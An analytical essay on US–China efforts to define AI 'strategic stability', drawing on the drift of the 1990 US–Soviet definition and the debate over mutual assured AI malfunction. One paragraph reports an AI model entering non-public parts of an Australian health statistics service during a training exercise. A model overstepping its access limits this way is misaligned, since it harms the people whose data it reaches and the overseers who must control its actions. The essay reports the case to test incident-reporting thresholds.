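# Keeping a negotiated AI stability concept from eroding as relative power shifts

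## What strategic stability means and what the US and China agreed in 2026

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear strategy. In its narrow sense, it means a state in which neither of two armed rivals gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a definition in June 1990. In May 2026, President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that their countries should build a relationship of strategic stability. In September, their governments announced an official dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

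A stability concept is an agreed statement of the condition two rivals are trying to preserve between them. Such statements tend to be short, and they have to last for years as the rivals' relative power shifts. A concept drifts when both sides keep the agreed term but come to mean different things by it, as happened with the 1990 definition. AI makes this problem worse because relative capability, meaning one side's ability compared with the other's, can change with a single generation of models, while a nuclear arsenal takes decades to build.

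### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategists divide strategic stability into two parts. Crisis stability means neither side has an incentive to strike first in a crisis. Arms-race stability means neither side has an incentive to build up forces to gain an advantage or deny one to the other.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in fixed silos whose positions the other side knows, and each missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo, it can fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 of the other side's silos with their 200 warheads, and still have 80 missiles with 800 warheads. This is dangerous even if neither government is aggressive. In a serious crisis, each must assume that the other has made the same calculation, and a frightened leader may conclude that firing first is safer.

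If every missile instead carries a single warhead, destroying one silo takes two missiles. An attacker that fires all 100 of its missiles destroys 50 silos and then faces 50 surviving missiles with none of its own. If both countries move their missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find, an attacker has no target. Strategists call such forces survivable, because enough of them would outlast an attack to strike back. A leader with survivable forces does not have to rush to launch, and neither does the rival.

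Missile defences complicate the calculation. Interceptors that could never stop 100 missiles might well stop the 50 that survive a first strike. Their owner may regard them as purely defensive, but planners on the other side have to treat them as the second stage of a possible attack.

The same forces produce or prevent an arms race. When missiles carry ten warheads each, every missile one country adds can destroy five of its rival's silos, so the rival has good reason to build more in reply. When both countries rely on hidden submarines, an extra missile doesn't help either one disarm the other, so the rival can ignore it. The two kinds of stability usually go together, but not always. Two countries with undetectable submarines might have no reason to strike first today, while each spends heavily on ways to find the other's submarines and on more missiles in case the other succeeds.

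The June 1990 statement, which the Russian arms-control scholar Arbatov quotes in *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability*, addressed this problem. It defined stability as a relationship between the two countries with the effect of "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike". The two governments would seek a mutually acceptable "relationship between strategic offensive and defensive arms", which answers the worry about interceptors. They would reduce "the concentration of warheads on strategic delivery vehicles", which means moving from ten warheads per missile towards one. They would also give priority to "highly survivable systems", such as the submarines in the example. Arbatov stresses that stability in this definition is a condition both sides accept, and that it served as the basis for cutting arsenals together. He says the American and Russian interpretations have since diverged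 so far that almost no common ground remains.

Governments also use "strategic stability" more broadly to mean a calm and predictable relationship between major powers, including in trade, technology and diplomacy. A statement can use the phrase this way without mentioning weapons. The American and Chinese texts of 2026 use it in this broader sense.

### From nuclear control to a "relationship of strategic stability"

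The AI commitment closest to the narrow sense came before the phrase. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This bears on crisis stability because a machine that could launch without a human order would give the other side a new reason to fear a sudden strike. The commitment doesn't cover an AI system that reads radar data and reports an incoming attack, or one that ranks targets for a commander, as long as a person makes the final decision. The leaders did not define what counts as control or set out a way for either side to check the other's compliance.

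After a session in May 2024, the US and China went more than two years without official talks on AI, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, credits the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 with the decision to resume them.

At that summit, the presidents also agreed to work towards "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", founded on fairness and reciprocity, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* of 17 May 2026. The sentence opens a list of results that the White House presented as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. It does not mention weapons, incentives to strike or the balance of forces, and the White House did not define the phrase. Diplomats sometimes leave a term vague on purpose, and the vagueness may yet prove useful,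 but it means that the 2026 phrase has little in common with the 1990 definition beyond the words "strategic stability".

Beijing repeated the phrase after Xi's state visit to Washington in September but added the word "respect", which does not appear in the White House's sentence from May. The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), bases the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". It lists strategic stability first and AI seventh, after tariffs and narcotics and before the loan of two giant pandas. No clause connects the AI item to the stability item.

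### What each government published in September

The September agreement on AI consists of a dialogue and an incident channel. Each government issued its own summary, and the two have nearly the same structure. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes passages from both. The table below gives their wording and each side's version of the stability phrase.

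| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship | "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" (May) | "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (September) |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
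| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But none of the eight Chinese items records such an agreement, and Beijing kept using "AI" throughout.

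The difference does little harm while everyone understands the two names as synonyms, but it could do more later. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting an awkward incident could one day argue that the channel covers only such systems. "AI" is broad enough to include spam filters and photo software. Neither summary contains a definition that would settle which systems the channel covers.

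The American wording was "by November" and Beijing's English summary had "in November", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version. *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), a Chinese Ministry of Commerce official's explanation of the September trade talks, set the next dialogue for before the end of November, which is closer to the American wording.

According to the same explanation, Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead the dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, and they held a first exchange during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report from before the meeting, described it as the first official session devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*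 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the American proposal left out export controls on advanced chips.

In a separate paragraph after its eight items, Xinhua reported that the US and Chinese armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A nuclear strategist would look to this memorandum for crisis stability, but the summary does not link it to AI. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

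### An incident channel without a threshold

Neither government has published a threshold for when an incident is serious enough that one side should tell the other. EconoTimes, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), found that the public statements also omit who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert. Bessent has spoken of swift notice of a serious incident involving a country's own models, but the country that had the incident would still decide whether it was serious. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack.

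Proposals for the missing threshold differ. As Stan described it, the American proposal in September concerned incidents that count as threats to national security. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, took model failures as the standard case in its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article drew on people close to the Chinese negotiating team, who explained that time had run short in September and that the specifics would have to wait for November. Yuyuan Tantian called on the two sides to agree on which situations count as major risks, which model behaviour amounts to a severe loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should follow if one side fails to report.

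Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* conflicts with that last demand because it would keep the channel voluntary and free of enforceable commitments. The channel would cover shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and unintended cross-border effects. Incidents that one government considers hostile acts by the other would go through other channels. A duty with consequences would penalize silence, but it would also give each government a reason to interpret its duty as narrowly as it could. A voluntary channel avoids that incentive but doesn't ensure that either government will use it.

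OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health insurance statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The event would plausibly qualify under Logogram's list, since the model accessed a system it should not have and the effects crossed a border. It probably would not meet a national-security threshold. Under Yuyuan Tantian's approach, the answer would depend on a grading scale that nobody has written. Two governments acting in good faith could therefore disagree about whether Washington had to call Beijing.

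The two sides also differ on how far the talks should reach. Yuyuan Tantian wanted AI governance to be part of a wider framework that lets more countries be heard. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, who wrote after the summit that dialogue must not become a path to global governance.

### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com,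 reports that he expected exchanges on how to test advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next AI dialogue as set for November and did not mention any session taking place. The leaders' meeting may have replaced it, or the officials may have met without announcing it.

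The closest thing to a result was Bessent's statement to CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be "involved" in such decisions. This is broader than the Lima commitment of 2024 to human control, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. One minister's account in an interview is also weaker evidence than an agreed text. BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported a further agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and its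 summary does not specify the guardrails.

The wider rivalry continued during these talks. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the two governments still disagreed over AI chips and export controls. At the September summit that created the incident channel, Trump expressed reluctance to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

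That remark points to the difficulty of drafting a shared AI concept. The country with the most powerful models will probably have the most serious incidents to report, so a broad duty to report burdens it more than its rival. If the lead changes hands, so does the burden, and a government that once asked for full disclosure may come to prefer a narrow reading of "incident". The meanings of "control" and "stability" can shift in the same way. The leading government can take stability to mean that nobody disturbs its position, while the other can take it to mean that nobody stops it from catching up. What would a text have to contain for both governments to keep reading these words the same way after the balance between them changes?

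## How the 1990 US–Russian definition stopped being shared

Neither government ever withdrew the 1990 statement. In the 2010s, American officials still used "strategic stability" mostly for the incentives that nuclear forces create to strike first, while Russian officials also applied it to conventional missiles, foreign-backed protest movements and the flow of information across borders. There are four main explanations for this drift: Russian power collapsed, the text gave the parties too little to measure, no standing body maintained it, or the two sides never meant the same thing. Each explanation implies a different start date, so dating the drift helps to choose between them.

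### From one text to separate readings

In a statement of 1 June 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev set goals for the talks that would follow START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that their negotiators were then finishing (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The goals include an "appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses". The statement has no sentence beginning "strategic stability is", but later analysts treat its list of goals as the definition.

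The two presidents signed START I in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. In January 1993 Russia and the United States signed START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles, but it never came into force. Neither treaty settled the relationship between offence and defence. Instead, the two governments repeatedly tied strategic stability to the ABM Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. They did so in a 1997 statement by Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin on further arms cuts (reproduced in Atomwaffen A-Z, 1997) and again in the *Joint Statement Between the United States and the Russian Federation* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999).

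Clinton and Vladimir Putin issued a longer statement of principles in June 2000, in which they called the ABM Treaty a "cornerstone of strategic stability" (Federation of American Scientists, 2000). They also agreed that the spread of missiles was a "potentially significant change in the strategic situation". The closing paragraphs commit both countries to treating offensive and defensive arms together (United Nations, 2000). Each side could cite the statement for its own position, Moscow by pointing to the treaty's importance and Washington by pointing to the new threat. Clinton acknowledged that the two sides had not yet agreed on how to address the threat (American Presidency Project). The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

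The New START treaty of 2010 capped both countries' long-range nuclear forces. The two governments reopened talks on strategic stability after a summit in June 2021, but Washington suspended them when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described the meeting as either a possible turning point or a soon-forgotten photo opportunity. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not define strategic stability, name a body to run the dialogue or set a date. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic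 summit* (2026) reported that officials had little hope of a major deal beforehand.

China's part in the declaration adds another possible reading. Acton (2013) found in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that much Chinese writing treats balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability. On that view, two countries of unequal strength cannot simply adopt the American and Soviet version.

### What each government put into the term

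McDowell's *Stability by Any Other Name*, a chapter for the Russian research organisation PIR Center, traces the term "strategic stability" through Russian doctrine. The 2010 military doctrine lists attempts to destabilise individual states and to undermine strategic stability as a single danger. It names no countries, but McDowell takes it to refer to the "colour revolutions", the protest movements that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. Acton reads the same passage more narrowly, as closer to the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states. Elsewhere in the doctrine the term appears beside nuclear deterrence, much as it did in 1990. The doctrine also lists missile defences, weapons in space and long-range conventional precision weapons as dangers.

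In 2011 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the UN General Assembly that further nuclear cuts were inseparable from progress on "all aspects" of international security and strategic stability. His examples went beyond the doctrine by including imbalances in conventional forces.

The 2014 doctrine uses "strategic stability" only once. Passages that otherwise follow the 2010 text use "global and regional stability" instead. The doctrine also adds a new danger, the use of information technology against a state's sovereignty and political independence. In the 2016 information-security doctrine, the government objected to other countries using cross-border flows of information for geopolitical ends. McDowell infers from several documents that protecting Russia's "information sovereignty" had become part of the official understanding of strategic stability, though no Russian text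 states this outright.

The 2016 Foreign Policy Concept is more conventional on weapons. It favours new arms-control agreements, but only if they take into account "all factors affecting global strategic stability, without exception". It does not list these factors, so any unresolved factor can justify refusing a deal, and the other side cannot know what would satisfy the demand.

American documents of the same period use the term more narrowly but don't define it either. Acton counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. Most concern first-strike incentives. For example, the Nuclear Posture Review supported putting a single warhead on each land-based missile because this would reduce either side's reason to strike first. Other passages use the word more loosely, saying that nuclear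 weapons promote stability in key regions and that a nuclear test ban would strengthen strategic stability.

The political scientist Mikhail Troitskiy (2021), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also faults Washington. Troitskiy argues that in its 2018 review the Trump administration widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, and it then put a low-yield warhead on a submarine missile. Critics thought this made nuclear use more likely and contradicted the 1990 aim. While Russia had stretched the definition, the United States kept the narrow meaning but, on Troitskiy's account, acted against it.

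### How far the balance moved

Based on World Bank figures at market exchange rates, Russia's economy was about a twelfth the size of the American one in 1990, a fiftieth in 1999 and a seventh in 2013. The rouble's fall and recovery exaggerate the swing, but military spending moved in the same direction. Based on estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the United States spent more than thirty times as much as Russia on its military in 2000, and seven to eight times as much in 2013.

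The balance of conventional forces in Europe changed too. A November 1990 treaty allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each. After the Pact and the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia's share was 6,400, and in 1999 three former Pact members joined NATO. Long-range nuclear forces were the exception, because successive treaties kept US and Russian limits equal.

During the Cold War, NATO expected that it might have to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war. Pavel Zolotarev, deputy director of a Russian institute for American studies, argues in *Strategic Stability Revisited* (2017) that Russia now faces that choice. The side with weaker conventional forces has reason to include them in any calculation of stability, while the stronger side has reason to leave them out. Zolotarev's account is partisan and describes Ukraine's change of government in 2014 as a Western-backed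 coup, but the reversal in conventional strength does not depend on that claim.

### Whether lost power explains the dates

The timing suggests that weakness did not cause Russia to redefine strategic stability. The power gap was widest in the 1990s, but the broader Russian readings that McDowell documents begin in 2010, after a decade of growth. In 1993 Moscow did drop the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, as one would expect given the state of its army, but it kept signing joint statements with Washington on strategic stability. Zolotarev describes Russia's reaction to the American exit from the ABM Treaty as unemotional, and in 2002 Russia agreed to cut strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200.

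American conduct fits the power explanation better. Washington abandoned the main agreed limit on missile defence when Russia could do little about it. Zolotarev quotes the Russian analyst Sergei Kortunov, who complained in 2003 that the United States treated Russia as a partner "incapable of responding appropriately in the foreseeable future".

A revised explanation is that the stronger party drops the part of a concept that constrains it while the power gap is wide, and the weaker party reopens the meaning once it has recovered enough to refuse new agreements. This is plausible, but it is easy to fit an explanation to dates that are already known.

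The power explanation also doesn't account for an early change that both sides made together. In the 1994 *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* (Public Papers of the Presidents), Clinton and Yeltsin took "a broad view of strategic stability" and used it to introduce commitments on chemical and biological weapons. The commitments were useful, and neither president was trying to gain an advantage over the other. But they applied the term to weapons that have little to do with a disarming nuclear strike, without saying what it excluded.

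### The clause that nobody could measure

Some parts of the 1990 statement were easier to check than others. Each side could count the warheads on each of the other's missiles and estimate what share of its forces would survive an attack. But neither could tell when the relationship between offence and defence had become "appropriate", because the presidents gave no number of interceptors and no method for deciding. If vagueness caused the drift, the dispute should have begun with that clause, and agreement on the measurable parts should have lasted longer.

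Both predictions broadly hold. Troitskiy places the erosion in the 1990s and links it to missile defence. Meanwhile, forces changed in the direction the countable clauses called for. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, Arbatov (2019) calculates that the ratio of warheads to missiles and bombers fell from about 5:1 before START I to 2:1. Over the same period, the share of weapons more likely to survive an attack rose from 30–40 per cent to 60–70 per cent.

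Arbatov also describes models of a nuclear exchange in which an attacker can destroy at most half of the other side's forces, and must use 20 per cent more weapons than it destroys. If each side had 1,000 weapons, the attacker would use 600 to destroy 500. It would then have 400 left against 500, so striking first would leave it worse off.

The balance was more stable in 2019 than in 1990 by this test, yet the two governments disagreed more about stability. Arbatov's figures cover nuclear forces, while much of Moscow's complaint was about interceptors and conventional weapons.

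But better measurement alone would not have been enough. The United States left the ABM Treaty even though it contained specific limits. An operational definition, one tied to something both sides can check, lets them see when one of them has changed its position, but it can't prevent either from leaving.

### Meetings without a mandate

The only recurring duty in the 1990 statement was for the two countries to tell each other, at the start of each year while START I lasted, about planned changes in their numbers of strategic offensive arms. This exchange kept the figures up to date but did not require anyone to check whether the two governments still understood strategic stability in the same way.

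Later arrangements came closer. In 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin told their experts to "compare conceptual approaches". In 2000, Clinton and Putin launched a Strategic Stability Cooperation Initiative, and experts wrote a plan to implement it. The initiative's text, in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2000), again calls the ABM Treaty a cornerstone. The United States left the treaty less than two years later. The Acronym Institute's *Joint Declaration on New Strategic Relationship* (2002) records the creation of a Consultative Group for Strategic Security, led by foreign and defence ministers.

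If the lack of a joint body had caused the drift, these arrangements should have slowed it, but there is little sign that they did. However, the ministers' group had a mandate only to share information and discuss strategic issues, with no power to interpret or amend the 1990 list. Even the term had changed, since the group's name referred to "strategic security". Regular meetings were therefore not enough, but it is unclear from this case how a body with authority over the definition would have performed.

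This explanation also cannot account for the timing of the American break in 2002 or the Russian widening around 2010, because no body had that authority at any point after 1990. The lack of that authority does help explain why nobody repaired the disagreement once it was visible.

### Did the two sides ever share it?

The historian James Cameron argues in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) that Washington and Moscow never shared a concept of strategic stability. In his account, both governments used the term to justify what they already wanted, and START I embodied Washington's version.

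The dispute began with the make-up of the two arsenals. By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviet Union kept 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in silos that an attacker could target. The United States kept 24 per cent on land-based missiles and 50 per cent on submarines. Treating land-based missiles with many warheads as the most dangerous weapons would therefore constrain Moscow far more than Washington.

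The Reagan administration did not talk about stability when it first proposed the START talks in 1981. It began to do so in 1982, under pressure from the nuclear freeze movement, and applied the term mainly to Soviet heavy missiles. A year later, Reagan proposed space-based missile defences and presented them as the way to more lasting stability. Soviet leaders thought such defences would destroy stability by weakening their ability to retaliate. The table below, which follows Cameron, gives the positions when talks reopened in 1985 and the result in 1991.

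| Issue | Washington in 1985 | Moscow in 1985 | START I in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | no link to cuts in offensive arms | no cuts without new limits | no link and no new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | limit more strictly than other arms | no special limits | Soviet force cut from 308 to 154 |
| Long-range cruise missiles at sea | no limits | ban | up to 880 nuclear missiles each, outside the treaty limits and without verification |
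| Long-range cruise missiles on aircraft | allow | ban | allowed, with generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | ban | allow | allowed, within set areas |

Cameron scores this as three American wins, one compromise that favoured the United States and one Soviet win. The treaty counted an American B-52 bomber as carrying ten long-range cruise missiles, though it could carry 20, so the United States could deploy about 3,000 of these missiles and count only 1,500. The treaty's nominal limit was 6,000 warheads for each side, but American officials expected that the United States could field up to 9,500 and the Soviet Union about 7,000.

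The strongest evidence for Cameron's argument concerns mobile missiles. Like submarines, they are hard to find, which the 1990 definition treats as stabilising. American officials acknowledged this in private, but still objected to Soviet mobile missiles because the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them, which an official who wanted stability in the 1990 sense would have welcomed.

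Gorbachev knew how lopsided the deal was and compared American concessions to sunflower seeds. Cameron argues that Gorbachev accepted it because he believed small nuclear advantages were meaningless and increasingly needed economic relief. The language of stability also let him present the outcome as a deal between equals. Meanwhile, his advisers hoped to use the follow-on talks promised in June 1990 to recover ground on missile defence and counting rules.

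In the 1990 text, the drafters singled out "heavy missiles" and land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which were Washington's main concerns, and did not mention cruise missiles. They addressed Moscow's main concern in the clause on offence and defence, which set no limit and left the matter to later talks.

Arbatov, by contrast, argues that in 1990 both sides came to regard a nuclear first strike by either as an act of aggression. He says they agreed on the content of strategic stability while negotiating START I, wrote its principles into that treaty and carried them into later ones. He thinks both countries damaged this shared understanding later by changing their war plans and beginning a new arms race. In his article on the 1990 definition, he therefore proposed updating the norm.

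The two sides had already agreed in June 1979, in the *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations* (CVCE), that strengthening strategic stability served both their interests, and they used the phrase again throughout the 1990s. Arbatov therefore overstates when he writes that they formally invoked the concept for the first and last time in 1990. His claim does hold for the 1990 list of criteria, which was much more specific than the phrase.

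Cameron and Arbatov disagree largely because they ask different questions. Cameron asks whose list of dangerous weapons the treaty adopted, while Arbatov asks whether the resulting forces made a first strike less attractive. Halving the Soviet heavy missile force favoured the United States, but it could also make both sides safer, because those missiles were both tempting targets and powerful first-strike weapons. Cameron records that some Soviet diplomats supported the cut for this reason. The two sides shared a norm about vulnerable missiles with many warheads, but not about missile defence or accurate weapons on submarines and aircraft.

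If Cameron's explanation is right, the disputes of 1985 should have returned with the same content, and they did. After New START, Russia asked for the next treaty to cover missile defences, space weapons and conventional weapons able to destroy nuclear forces, which closely matches the old Soviet list. Cameron interprets this as an attempt to recover what Gorbachev gave away. Washington still wanted to negotiate only on nuclear weapons, but now including Russia's shorter-range ones.

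This explanation does not account for the colour revolutions or information sovereignty, which were never part of the START dispute. Troitskiy traces these to the 2010s, when Russian leaders feared that the United States was trying to overthrow them. They came to see the threat of nuclear use as protecting their regime, and a definition limited to avoiding nuclear strikes as an attempt to disarm Russia.

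The original disagreement therefore explains most of the ways the two governments' readings diverged. Both could sign anyway because the clause on defence was vague. Changes in power help to explain when each government acted on its own reading. The most useful warning for drafters is that the 1990 text listed a subject the governments had agreed on alongside one on which they had postponed agreement, without marking which was which.

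### The case for dropping the concept

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has called strategic stability a myth and argued for abandoning the concept. His historical research gives one reason to distrust the calculations behind it. Washington based its idea of a stable balance on mistaken estimates of both sides' vulnerability. In the 1970s, American officials feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the US land-based force, but Cameron, citing Podvig, reports that Moscow was struggling to make its missiles accurate enough. American analysts also believed that as many as 650 Soviet land-based missiles could survive an American strike, but the true figure in 1979 was about 300.

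There are other arguments for abandoning the concept. Acton cites critics who object that countries go to war over politics, whereas the theory treats a misunderstanding about who will shoot first as the main danger. Zolotarev wants to replace the existing approach, writing that it has "already become an impediment" to reductions because it ties stability to each side's ability to destroy the other. Extending it to more countries could require the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan to have equal arsenals, which Zolotarev considers absurd. Cameron concludes that the START outcome depended on who could hold out longer, and that stability played no significant independent role.

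Acton replies that the theory never claimed to explain every war. It concerns only the fear of being struck first in a severe crisis, and a narrow definition is still useful for that. Bad models of a nuclear exchange are a reason to improve the models. Troitskiy would keep the 1990 meaning for nuclear weapons and write a separate concept for the wider relationship, under which Washington and Moscow could reassure each other about cyberattacks or interference in domestic politics. That would reduce the pressure to fit every grievance into one term.

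Abandoning the term would remove a source of confusion, but the disputes over missile defence and conventional forces would continue under another name. The 2002 change to "strategic security" settled neither dispute.

### Signs that the meaning was changing

Officials could have noticed the drift from public texts, or from their own negotiating files, at several points:

- September 1989: Gorbachev proposed to "set aside, for the time being, our conceptual argument" over space weapons so that START could proceed. The parties had postponed a dispute about the meaning of stability nine months before they published their definition.
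- July 1991: When it signed START I, Moscow issued a unilateral statement, a declared reading that Washington had not accepted. It said that an American exit from the ABM Treaty could be grounds for leaving START I.
- September 1994: Clinton and Yeltsin extended the term to chemical and biological weapons without setting a new boundary.
- June 2000: One joint statement contained both governments' positions on missile defence, and Clinton said that they had not resolved the difference.
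- May 2002: The two governments named their new consultative group after "strategic security" and gave it no task concerning the 1990 definition.
- February to April 2010: Moscow and Washington published nuclear policy documents within weeks of each other. Both used the language of stability without defining it, and they attached it to different dangers.
- 2011: Lavrov made further nuclear cuts depend on "all aspects" of strategic stability, a condition with no end point.
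- December 2014: Russia's new doctrine had "global and regional stability" in places where the previous one had "strategic stability".
- June 2021: Presidents Joe Biden and Putin agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought, but did not repeat the 1990 commitment to remove incentives for a first strike.
- November 2026: Three governments pledged to maintain strategic stability nine months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired, and none of them said what they were maintaining.

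## Choosing what an AI stability concept should describe

The negotiators of 1990 focused on one main danger, a nuclear first strike, though they disagreed about which weapons caused it. Nobody has settled on an equivalent for AI. Officials and researchers use "stability" for at least five different conditions, and a government could welcome one while rejecting another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability". The table lists the five conditions and what two governments would need to see to conclude that each one holds.

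| What "AI stability" could mean | What the governments would need to observe |
|---|---|
| Neither side gains by attacking the other's AI projects | Neither starts a project so threatening that the other would attack it, or an attack would achieve too little to be worth the risk |
| Neither side gets far ahead | The gap in models or computing power stays within an agreed range |
| Neither side's AI threatens the other's nuclear deterrent or sovereignty | Each side's nuclear forces could still retaliate, and neither deploys AI-based weapons that could disarm or conquer the other |
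| Neither side mistakes an AI accident for an attack | Each side reports serious accidents, the other responds, and both can tell a malfunction from an order |
| The relationship as a whole stays steady | Talks continue and disputes stay contained, with no agreed technical test |

### Attacks on a rival's AI projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A country that fully automated AI research, so that AI systems designed their own successors, could leap ahead of its rivals to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could then use superintelligence to develop weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals would not trust a promise to use such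 power peacefully, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and moving up to strikes on data centres if those failed. If governments expect this, they have little to gain from a bid for dominance.

Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on a threat to attack first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues that this reverses Cold War logic, because the nuclear peace came from neither side being able to win by striking first. MAIM would discourage racing by preserving a reason to strike, so it offers arms-race stability but somewhat weakens crisis stability.

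For MAIM to work, each government must be able to see the other's most advanced projects, and critics doubt that it can. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that cost much less to train than its American counterparts. Washington could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and attack.

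In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis points out that the MAIM proposal is circular. Governments are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that monitoring can begin with espionage and develop into agreed verification, such as checks on the location of chips. They add that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test exactly where that threshold lies. This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM's red lines are vague, but a weaker one to Arnold's objection, because even a government with a vague red line has to notice when its rival is getting close.

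The argument over timing depends on how fast automated research would move. Arnold cites scenarios in which superintelligence emerges within minutes, hours or days, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the process at months to years. Abecassis also worries that AI research will be automated in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary, but they still hope to steer AI development away from its most dangerous forms. Abecassis wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI altogether, even though this would delay some of its benefits.

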